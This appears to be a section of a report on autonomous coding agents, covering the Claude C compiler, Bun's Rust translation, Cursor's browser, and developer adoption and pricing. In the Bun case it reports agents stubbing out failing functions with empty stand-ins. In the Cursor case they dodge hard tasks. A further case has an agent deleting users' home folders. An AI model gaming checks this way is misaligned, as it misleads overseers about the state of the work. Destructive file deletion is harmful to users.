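Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback that the agents relied on, and didn't direct them from day to day. A simple loop started a new session whenever one ended, for nearly 2,000 sessions in all. The agents chose their own tasks and marked each one as taken by saving a small text file.

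He still had to step in when they got stuck. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block commits that did this. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. To fix this, Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, for most of the Linux files and the new compiler for only a random selection. If Linux then failed to run, the fault was in that selection, so each agent could work on a different bug. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) rightly qualifies the claim that the agents worked without human intervention.

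The compiler still depends on GCC for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the agents' code for that step came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimizations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults but only partly succeeded. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

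Carlini had given earlier models the same task. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Leaving agents alone for two weeks therefore became worthwhile only once the model was good enough, though Carlini may also have improved the harness between attempts.

### Moving Bun to Rust

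Bun runs JavaScript programs and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. Bun was then 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. The language Rust prevents many of these mistakes, so Sumner, who created Bun, decided to test whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 could translate the whole program into Rust.

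The agents had an unusually complete specification, because the old program already did everything the new one had to do. Bun also had about 60,000 tests that worked on either version. Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one model run wrote the translation, two more checked it for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them.

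He then watched the agents for most of the 11 days and usually fixed problems by changing their instructions rather than the code. Two minutes into the first full run, for example, agents began undoing each other's work. Later, some replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins.

The Rust version passed every test on six platforms, and Sumner merged it on 14 May. The team later found and fixed 19 things that the translation had broken. Sumner thinks that the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, and that Bun's team would never have done it.

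Outsiders have confirmed some of the benefits. Prisma, a company that runs customers' apps on Bun, reran a test that reads the same file over and over. The old version was using more than 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. A fault that had left database connections stuck also disappeared. Willison (2026) found the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code in July, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic had already sent it to users.

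In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asked why anyone should trust tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code to check a million unreviewed lines. The objection is sound, though Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner. Sumner read a lot of the new code, but nobody could read a million lines carefully in 11 days. The tests are good evidence that the two versions behave alike in the situations the tests cover, but the 19 faults show that they didn't cover everything. Prisma, which is happy with the result, says that people still need to audit the parts of the code where Rust's memory protections don't fully apply.

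The stable release took much longer than the translation. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists several missed release dates and notes that the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests. Bun (2026) released the stable version on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The release included many new features, so the translation may account for only part of the delay.

### Relaying the work by hand

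Sumner published enough figures to estimate how much copying and pasting the Bun project would have required with a chat assistant, though the estimate depends on what counts as an exchange.

- Translating the files: 1,448 files × 4 model runs = 5,792 exchanges, if each run needs only one reply.
- The whole project: the agents also used groups of four runs to fix errors. If each of the project's 6,502 commits stands for one such group, the total is about 26,000. This is rough, because some early commits contained dozens of files.
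- Every search, edit and command: the models read 77.9 billion tokens in total. The harness sends the conversation so far with each call, so if the average prompt was 100,000 tokens long, there were about 780,000 calls. The prompt length is a guess, and halving it would double the number of calls.

| What the person relays | Exchanges | Working time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| One reply per run, file translation only | 5,792 | 2.4 weeks |
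| One reply per run, whole project | About 26,000 | 11 weeks |
| Every search, edit and command | About 780,000 | Over 6 years |

Relaying every call would take about twice as long as Sumner thinks the job would take by hand, so nobody would do it. But someone who knew Bun well could save the model most of its searching by pasting in the right files at the start. If that brought the total near 26,000 exchanges, the work would be very tedious but still much quicker than three years of engineers' time.

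The Bun project is therefore strong evidence that agents save effort, but not that the work was impossible without them. One person could not have matched the 11-day schedule, because 780,000 exchanges in 11 days is 49 a minute. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's history, found a median gap of nine seconds between commits. A large team with chat assistants could have gone faster than one person, but would have needed the same coordination as the agents.

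Some of the saving also came from automation rather than agency. Sumner's workflow followed a fixed sequence of writing, two reviews and correction, so an ordinary script could have sent each file to the model and saved the replies without letting the model choose anything, much as Agentless did for bug repair. Agency probably mattered more later, when the agents had to trace a failing test to its cause in a million lines of code.

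### A browser that didn't compile

Cursor's browser project went much less well. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that agents had worked for a week without human intervention and built a browser that "kind of works", as Goldman reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents...* (2026). On 16 January, two days after Lin's post, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile the published code and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), the programmer reported going back through 100 commits and finding none that compiled cleanly. The project had accepted recent changes even though its automatic checks were failing.

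In an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said he let the agents make small errors because requiring every commit to compile would have slowed them down. He said they usually fixed the errors within a few commits. The project had nearly 30,000 commits, made at an average of 60 to 180 an hour, so 100 commits would cover only about half an hour to two hours of work. The check by embedding-shapes therefore doesn't establish that the browser never compiled, but it does show that Cursor published a version outsiders couldn't run and that the errors lasted longer than Lin's account suggests. A week later, the browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, slowly and without JavaScript.

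Lin had given the agents the official web standards and pictures of correctly displayed pages to compare with their own results. He also had to redesign how they worked together. In his first design, agents had to wait for each other to update a shared file, and 20 of them did only as much work as two or three. After he removed the waiting, they avoided difficult tasks. A design in which some agents planned and others carried out the plans worked better.

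Once a run had started, Lin could stop it but not steer it. The browser was supposed to be built from scratch, but the agents included an outside library for page layout. Lin later said he had never told them which parts to write themselves. A developer checking in once a day could have corrected that, and would probably have noticed if the program had stopped compiling.

Cursor didn't publish the cost, but Lin mentions "trillions of tokens". Sumner's project averaged about $2.10 per million tokens, including tokens the model had already processed, which are cheaper. At that price, each trillion tokens would cost about $2 million. Cursor used different models and may have paid much less, but the browser almost certainly cost far more than the compiler.

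The programmer who had criticised Cursor then built a browser with a single agent, directing it over three days. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the browser had 20,000 lines of code, about an eightieth of the roughly 1.6 million in Cursor's. When Willison opened his own blog in it, the page looked right apart from a missing image. Cursor's browser was more ambitious, and its main purpose was to test how large groups of agents work together. Even so, a skilled person and one agent achieved a similar basic result with far less code, so most of the extra autonomy seems to have made little difference that a user would notice.

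Unattended agents can also do damage outside the project they are working on. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model had tried to set up a temporary folder and mistakenly deleted the user's home folder, which holds most personal files. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access to the computer and switched off both its restricted environment and automatic review. If users had been required to approve each command, they would have had a chance to prevent the deletion, though it is easy to approve a command without much thought when it seems to delete a temporary folder.

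### How far these projects generalise

The compiler and Bun projects are strong evidence that agents can work productively for days on a large program while a person mostly adjusts the tests and instructions. But three projects can't show how often this works, especially since companies have little reason to write about runs that failed.

All three also had unusually clear definitions of success. Carlini could compare his compiler with GCC, Sumner could compare the new Bun with the old one, and Lin had the web standards. The web shop has no existing version that handles vouchers correctly to compare against. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* concludes that repeating Sumner's success would take a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, extremely thorough tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well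 it will work. Without visible tests, agents did far worse at rebuilding programs in ProgramBench.

None of the three tried the same job with a chat assistant running the same model, so their reports can't show how much of the work the assistant could have done. The relay estimate covers only the labour of passing messages back and forth. It leaves out any mistakes a person would have caught, or introduced when tired.

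A finished translation also has to keep up with changes to the original program. In November 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, described agents that had turned its 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that in the same three weeks or so, the curl project had fixed about 200 bugs that remained in the Rust versions. Those versions will fall further behind unless someone keeps updating them. Bun avoided this problem because its own team switched to the translated code.

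## Why developers and companies moved to agents

Projects as large as the Bun translation are rare, but developers have moved to agents for everyday work too. In March 2025, Cursor had 2.5 times as many users of Tab, its completion tool, as of its agents. By early 2026, it had twice as many agent users as Tab users, according to InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model*. People may have switched because they got more done with agents, because agents were more pleasant to use, or because the companies that sell them promoted them heavily.

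### How far the move has gone

Cursor's ratio changed fivefold in about a year, but it measures how many people use each product, not how much work they do with it. Someone who runs an agent occasionally may count as much as someone who runs ten all day, and many people presumably use both. Agents also reduce the need for completion, because when an agent writes a whole function, the developer has no half-typed line for Tab to finish. The figures therefore don't show that developers stopped finding completion helpful when they typed code themselves.

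Cursor's staff attribute much of the move to agents to better models. In *Cursor's Third Era*, a Latent Space podcast interview, a Cursor employee called Jonas said that Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 had made agents markedly better at working out the details of a task alone. He also described a change in the harness. The company's cloud agents used to read and write code on computers that weren't set up to run the project, and staff mostly gave them small jobs such as rewording text. Once the agents could run the program and test their changes, staff began to give them whole features. Cloud agents now write 35% of the pull requests that Cursor's engineers merge, according to InfoQ.

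Jonas has a product to sell, but his account fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that Claude Code's effect rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. His account also means that people took up agents just as models became stronger and execution feedback improved, so their choice is weak evidence about the effect of autonomy alone.

Surveys by other companies also show developers moving to agents, but their figures differ from Cursor's and from each other. JetBrains, which makes code editors and sells AI tools for them, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. Its report, *AI Coding Agents* (2026), found that 90% used agents at work at least once a week and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found much lower use in an April poll of 1,100 people, which it compared with its 2025 survey.

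| Answer | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses agents at work | 31% | 59% |
| Plans to use agents | 17% | 4% |
| Uses only AI tools that aren't autonomous | 37% | 16% |
| Uses no AI tools | 14% | 21% |

The share of people who used AI only as a tool more than halved. But the share using no AI rose, which is unlikely to be true of developers in general and suggests that the two samples differed. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that people choose to take Stack Overflow's annual survey, mostly after seeing it on the company's site, blog or email list. It also notes that the survey's question about AI use changed in 2026. The exact size of the change is therefore uncertain, though its direction is clear.

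Chat remains more common than the Cursor figures might suggest. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users worked with coding agents and 63% with chatbots. Many developers seem to have started using agents without giving up chat.

### Agents under supervision

Most developers who use agents still supervise them closely. In the April poll, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% stopped them from making system changes without approval.

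JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) asked the same developers about the code they had produced in the previous month. On average, they reported that agents wrote 47% of it, and that they wrote 38% themselves with some help from AI and 27% without any. These shares add up to 112% because people chose from broad ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Scaled to total 100%, they are 42%, 34% and 24%. Only about 22% of developers had agents write more than four-fifths of their code, and even among those whose main tool was Claude Code, 32% did.

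The answers about trust help explain this caution. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents said they trusted AI's output when they could easily verify it, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. The company reports that 87% now have some trust in AI, up from 31% a year earlier. However, the new figure includes the 16% who trust it only for low-risk work, so the change in attitude is probably smaller than it looks.

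People also use AI mostly where mistakes are easy to find. In the same survey, 67% used it to write code in areas they knew well and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair systems that customers were using. Atlassian, which sells project management software, describes a similar attitude among engineers it studied. They wanted AI to point out a stalled pull request or an approaching deadline and let them decide what to do. This is close to the tool Karnofsky had in mind, although these engineers were talking about organising work rather than writing code. Most thought they might later trust AI to coordinate work by itself, in narrow areas and with strong safeguards.

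So the surveys show a large move towards agency and a much smaller one towards autonomy.

### Whether people simply find agents more convenient

Some of the evidence suggests people like agents because they are easy to use. The students in Balepur and colleagues' trial preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, even though they knew they understood their code less well, and many of METR's developers refused to work without AI. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) found that 91% of Claude Code's users were satisfied with it in January. But a satisfaction score leaves out people who tried a product and gave it up, and none of these results shows how much work anyone finished.

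The growth in Claude Code's use suggests that novelty wasn't its main attraction. JetBrains' surveys found that about 3% of developers used it at work in the spring of 2025, 18% in January 2026 and 39% by the summer. For about four-fifths of these users, it was the AI coding tool they used most. A product that most people abandoned after a few weeks could hardly have grown this way for more than a year. But the surveys didn't follow the same people over time, so they can't show how long anyone kept using it.

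Developers also don't seem to be stuck with the first tool they tried. According to JetBrains, Copilot's share fell from 29% to 21% in a year, and Cursor's fell from 18% to 12% in about six months. Both products had agents by then, so their losses aren't evidence against agents, but they show that people will leave a well-known product when they prefer another.

An Atlassian survey casts doubt on the idea that agents made everyone more productive. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% over a year in which agents spread. Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before they had AI.

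Developers may have forgotten how long tasks took before AI, or the respondents may have been a different mix of people. METR's first trial showed that people's estimates of the time AI saves them are too unreliable to be strong evidence of either large or small gains.

### When convenience is useful

Convenience and usefulness overlap, because saving people effort is useful. A person who no longer has to do a dull job benefits, like the drivers Gwern describes who would rather arrive than drive. Whether the employer also benefits depends on how the saved effort is used.

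Suppose the voucher bug takes 30 minutes to fix with either a chat assistant or an agent, but the agent needs only 10 minutes of the developer's attention.

- If she answers customers' emails in the other 20 minutes, the shop gains 20 minutes of work.
- If she watches the agent, the shop gains nothing that day, though she may have more energy for a hard problem in the afternoon.
- If she answers the emails but the agent's fix takes her colleague 25 minutes longer to review, the team loses five minutes, and she still has the easier day.

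In the last case, the agent is convenient for one person but makes more work for another. This may be happening, since engineering leaders in Atlassian's survey reported spending more time managing and correcting AI's output than developers did, according to InfoQ. A study that surveys only the people using the agent would miss that extra work.

Some people don't find agents convenient. One commenter quoted by InfoQ complained that reviewing code and constantly switching between tasks was so tiring that it became practically impossible to concentrate. A Reddit user said that Cursor's new interface "makes you lose any connection to your code". These are individual complaints, but they suggest that agents replace some of the effort of writing code with the effort of reviewing it.

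What people pay for is better evidence than what they say they like, because paying means giving something up. In the April poll, 38% of respondents saw cost as a barrier to using agents, down from 53% the year before. Executives were among the least concerned, with 75% disagreeing that cost was a barrier. Executives approve budgets, so their answer suggests that companies think agents are worth the money, though it doesn't show that companies have measured this.

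Most employees don't pay for their own tools, which weakens the link between price and value. A price also measures how much better a product is than the next best option, not how useful it is overall. One commenter reported spending $2,000 a week on Cursor with the most expensive models, then switching to a Claude Code subscription and getting as much done for a tenth of the price. The commenter was evidently willing to pay $2,000 a week for the work, but this doesn't show how much they would have paid to have an agent instead of a chat assistant.

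### What an agent run costs

The sellers' incentives depend on what agents cost to run, which is far more than completion costs. In Fattha and colleagues' experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 650,000 to 850,000 tokens per issue just to find the files that needed changing. If an editor sends the model 2,000 tokens of surrounding code for each completion and gets 30 back, the agent's search uses as many tokens as 320 to 420 completions.

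The typical Copilot user in Ziegler and colleagues' study saw 1,872 suggestions in four weeks. At 2,030 tokens each, that comes to about 3.8 million tokens:

1,872 × 2,030 ≈ 3,800,000

An agent would use as many in four to six searches, which a busy developer could run in a morning. The real total for completion would be somewhat higher, because editors also request suggestions that they never display. But completion models can be small and cheap.

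Tokens don't translate directly into money, but Sumner's project cost about $2.10 per million tokens, including discounts for repeated text. At that rate, finding the files for one issue would cost between $1.37 and $1.79. A developer who pays $10 a month could use up the whole subscription finding files for five to seven issues.

### From subscriptions to charges by usage

Cursor and GitHub both began with prices that took little account of these differences, and both gave them up.

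| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Cursor | The individual Pro plan moved from a limit on requests to a limit on computing |
| From September 2025 | Cursor | The Teams plan moved from a fixed fee per request to charges based on tokens |
| April 2026 | GitHub | Copilot stopped taking new individual subscribers and tightened its usage limits |
| June 2026 | GitHub | All Copilot plans moved to charges based on tokens |

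Cursor's new $20-a-month Pro plan included at least $20 of model use at model providers' prices. In *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*, the company also announced that it had removed its limit on how many tools an agent could use per request, and apologised for explaining the changes badly. Customers replied that they still couldn't tell how much use they had left, and one reported extra charges of $40 to $60.

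Cursor gave its reasons more fully when it changed the Teams plan. Until then, customers paid a flat eight cents for each extra request to Claude Sonnet. Cursor (2025) explained that a hard prompt could use ten times as many tokens as a simple one with the same model. A flat fee was therefore too high for a quick question about syntax and too low for a difficult job. By June 2026, Cursor was also charging an extra 25 cents per million tokens on most agent requests, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that copies the company's documentation.

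GitHub kept flat prices for longer and had more trouble. On 20 April 2026, it stopped accepting new customers for its Pro, Pro+ and Student plans. GitHub said that long sessions with several agents at once were using far more computing than the plans allowed for, and that a handful of requests could cost more than a customer's subscription. It advised people near their usage limits to run fewer agents in parallel and use cheaper models for simple tasks.

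A week later, GitHub (2026) announced that it would charge by usage from 1 June. It said that a quick chat question and an agent session lasting several hours could cost the customer the same, and that it had been absorbing much of the difference. It also said that "agentic usage is becoming the default". The monthly prices stayed the same, but each plan now came with credits equal to its price, so a $10 subscription bought $10 of model use. Code completion remained unlimited and used no credits.

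### Whether the sellers pushed people towards agents

Charging by the token can't explain the original move to agents on Copilot, because agents became common there before GitHub could earn more from heavier agent use. Under flat prices, a company lost money on its heaviest agent users. If GitHub had cared only about its income in early 2026, it would have steered people back to completion and chat, and in April it did ask some of them to use fewer agents.

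Commercial incentives could matter more from now on. A company that earns a margin on every token benefits when customers run agents for longer, and even when its harness wastes tokens. One Reddit user estimated that the same job with the same model used 12% of a day's allowance in Claude Code and 80% in Cursor. The allowances may differ in size, so the comparison doesn't show that Cursor wasted tokens, but customers would find it hard to tell if it did.

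Even under the new prices, GitHub gains from agents only when customers buy extra credits or when agents attract people who wouldn't otherwise subscribe. Copilot customers pay $10 whether they use only completion, which uses no credits, or spend all their credits on agents. Those who spend them all on agents cost GitHub much more to serve, so its most profitable individual subscriber may well be someone who never uses the agent.

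When a Cursor customer runs Claude, Cursor pays Anthropic for the tokens. That gives Cursor a reason to promote its own model, Composer 2, which it offers with higher usage limits than other companies' models.

Companies can also lose money on agents deliberately, to win customers or please investors. Latent Space describes Cursor as a "$50B Agent Lab", and a business that could offer only code completion would probably be worth far less. A company that loses money on each heavy user may therefore still have a commercial motive, though not immediate profit from those users.

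The evidence that product design moved people to agents is mixed. Cursor 3, released in 2026, has an interface built around running several agents at once and makes the code editor secondary. In *Meet the new Cursor*, founders Truell and Asif look forward to "fleets of agents" that improve software autonomously. But agent users already outnumbered Tab users when Cursor 3 came out, so its design can't have caused the change, though earlier versions may have encouraged it. People also had to open the new interface with a command and could switch back to the old one. One default setting does make Cursor money, because teams that use up their allowance keep working and pay for the extra usage unless someone sets a limit.

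Besides selling agents to programmers, the leading AI companies want to use them to automate AI research. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. A company with that aim needs systems that can run experiments by themselves, and would develop coding agents even if its customers were content with chat. Tallinn predicted something similar in 2011, that rival teams would use early systems as programmers. The goal of automating research explains why companies supply agents, but not why 39% of developers use Claude Code at work.

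There was also a technical reason to start with programming. Code comes with tests that a computer can run thousands of times without a person, so a company can automatically reward a model for fixes that work, as the Kimi-Dev researchers did. Legal advice and marketing plans can't be checked as quickly. Agents may therefore have improved faster at programming than at other work because training was more effective there, even without any special effort to sell them. The developers' answers fit this explanation, since they trust AI most where they can easily check its work.

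Sales efforts probably affected how fast people tried agents and which ones they chose. They explain less well why people kept using agents, because users switched products readily and their heavy use cost the sellers a lot. Firm evidence on renewals would help test this, especially from customers who paid full price.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

In some situations, the three explanations lead to different predictions.

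| What to observe | If agents are more useful | If they are mainly convenient | If selling drives their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work per hour of the whole team's time | It rises | It stays about the same | It stays about the same |
| What people choose after months with both chat and an agent on the same model | Agents for jobs where they save the most work | Agents for nearly everything | Whichever the product opens first |
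| What happens when people pay for each token themselves | They drop agents only for small jobs | They drop agents for most jobs | They drop agents once discounts end |

Companies could easily test the effect of defaults. Cursor could open the agent panel for a random half of its new users and a chat panel for the rest, with the same model in both. If the two groups still worked differently six months later, the default would explain much of the choice between chat and agents. If both groups had come to work the same way, people would be choosing for their own reasons.

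GitHub's change in billing came close to a price experiment. Monthly subscribers to its individual plans began paying by the token on 1 June 2026, while annual subscribers kept paying per request until their year ran out. GitHub could compare how often each group ran agents before and after that date, and on what size of job. If monthly subscribers stopped using agents for one-line fixes but kept using them for long tasks, that would suggest they had chosen agents because they were useful. If they went back to chat for nearly everything, it would seem more likely that they had chosen agents for convenience while someone else covered the cost.

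The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because people who pay for a year in advance are probably keener, and on the same day GitHub made requests to many models count for more under the annual plans. GitHub's business customers offer a second test, because they got $30 of credits per person each month from June to August and then the standard $19. Employers pay for these plans, so a fall in agent use that September would show what managers, rather than developers, thought the extra runs were worth.
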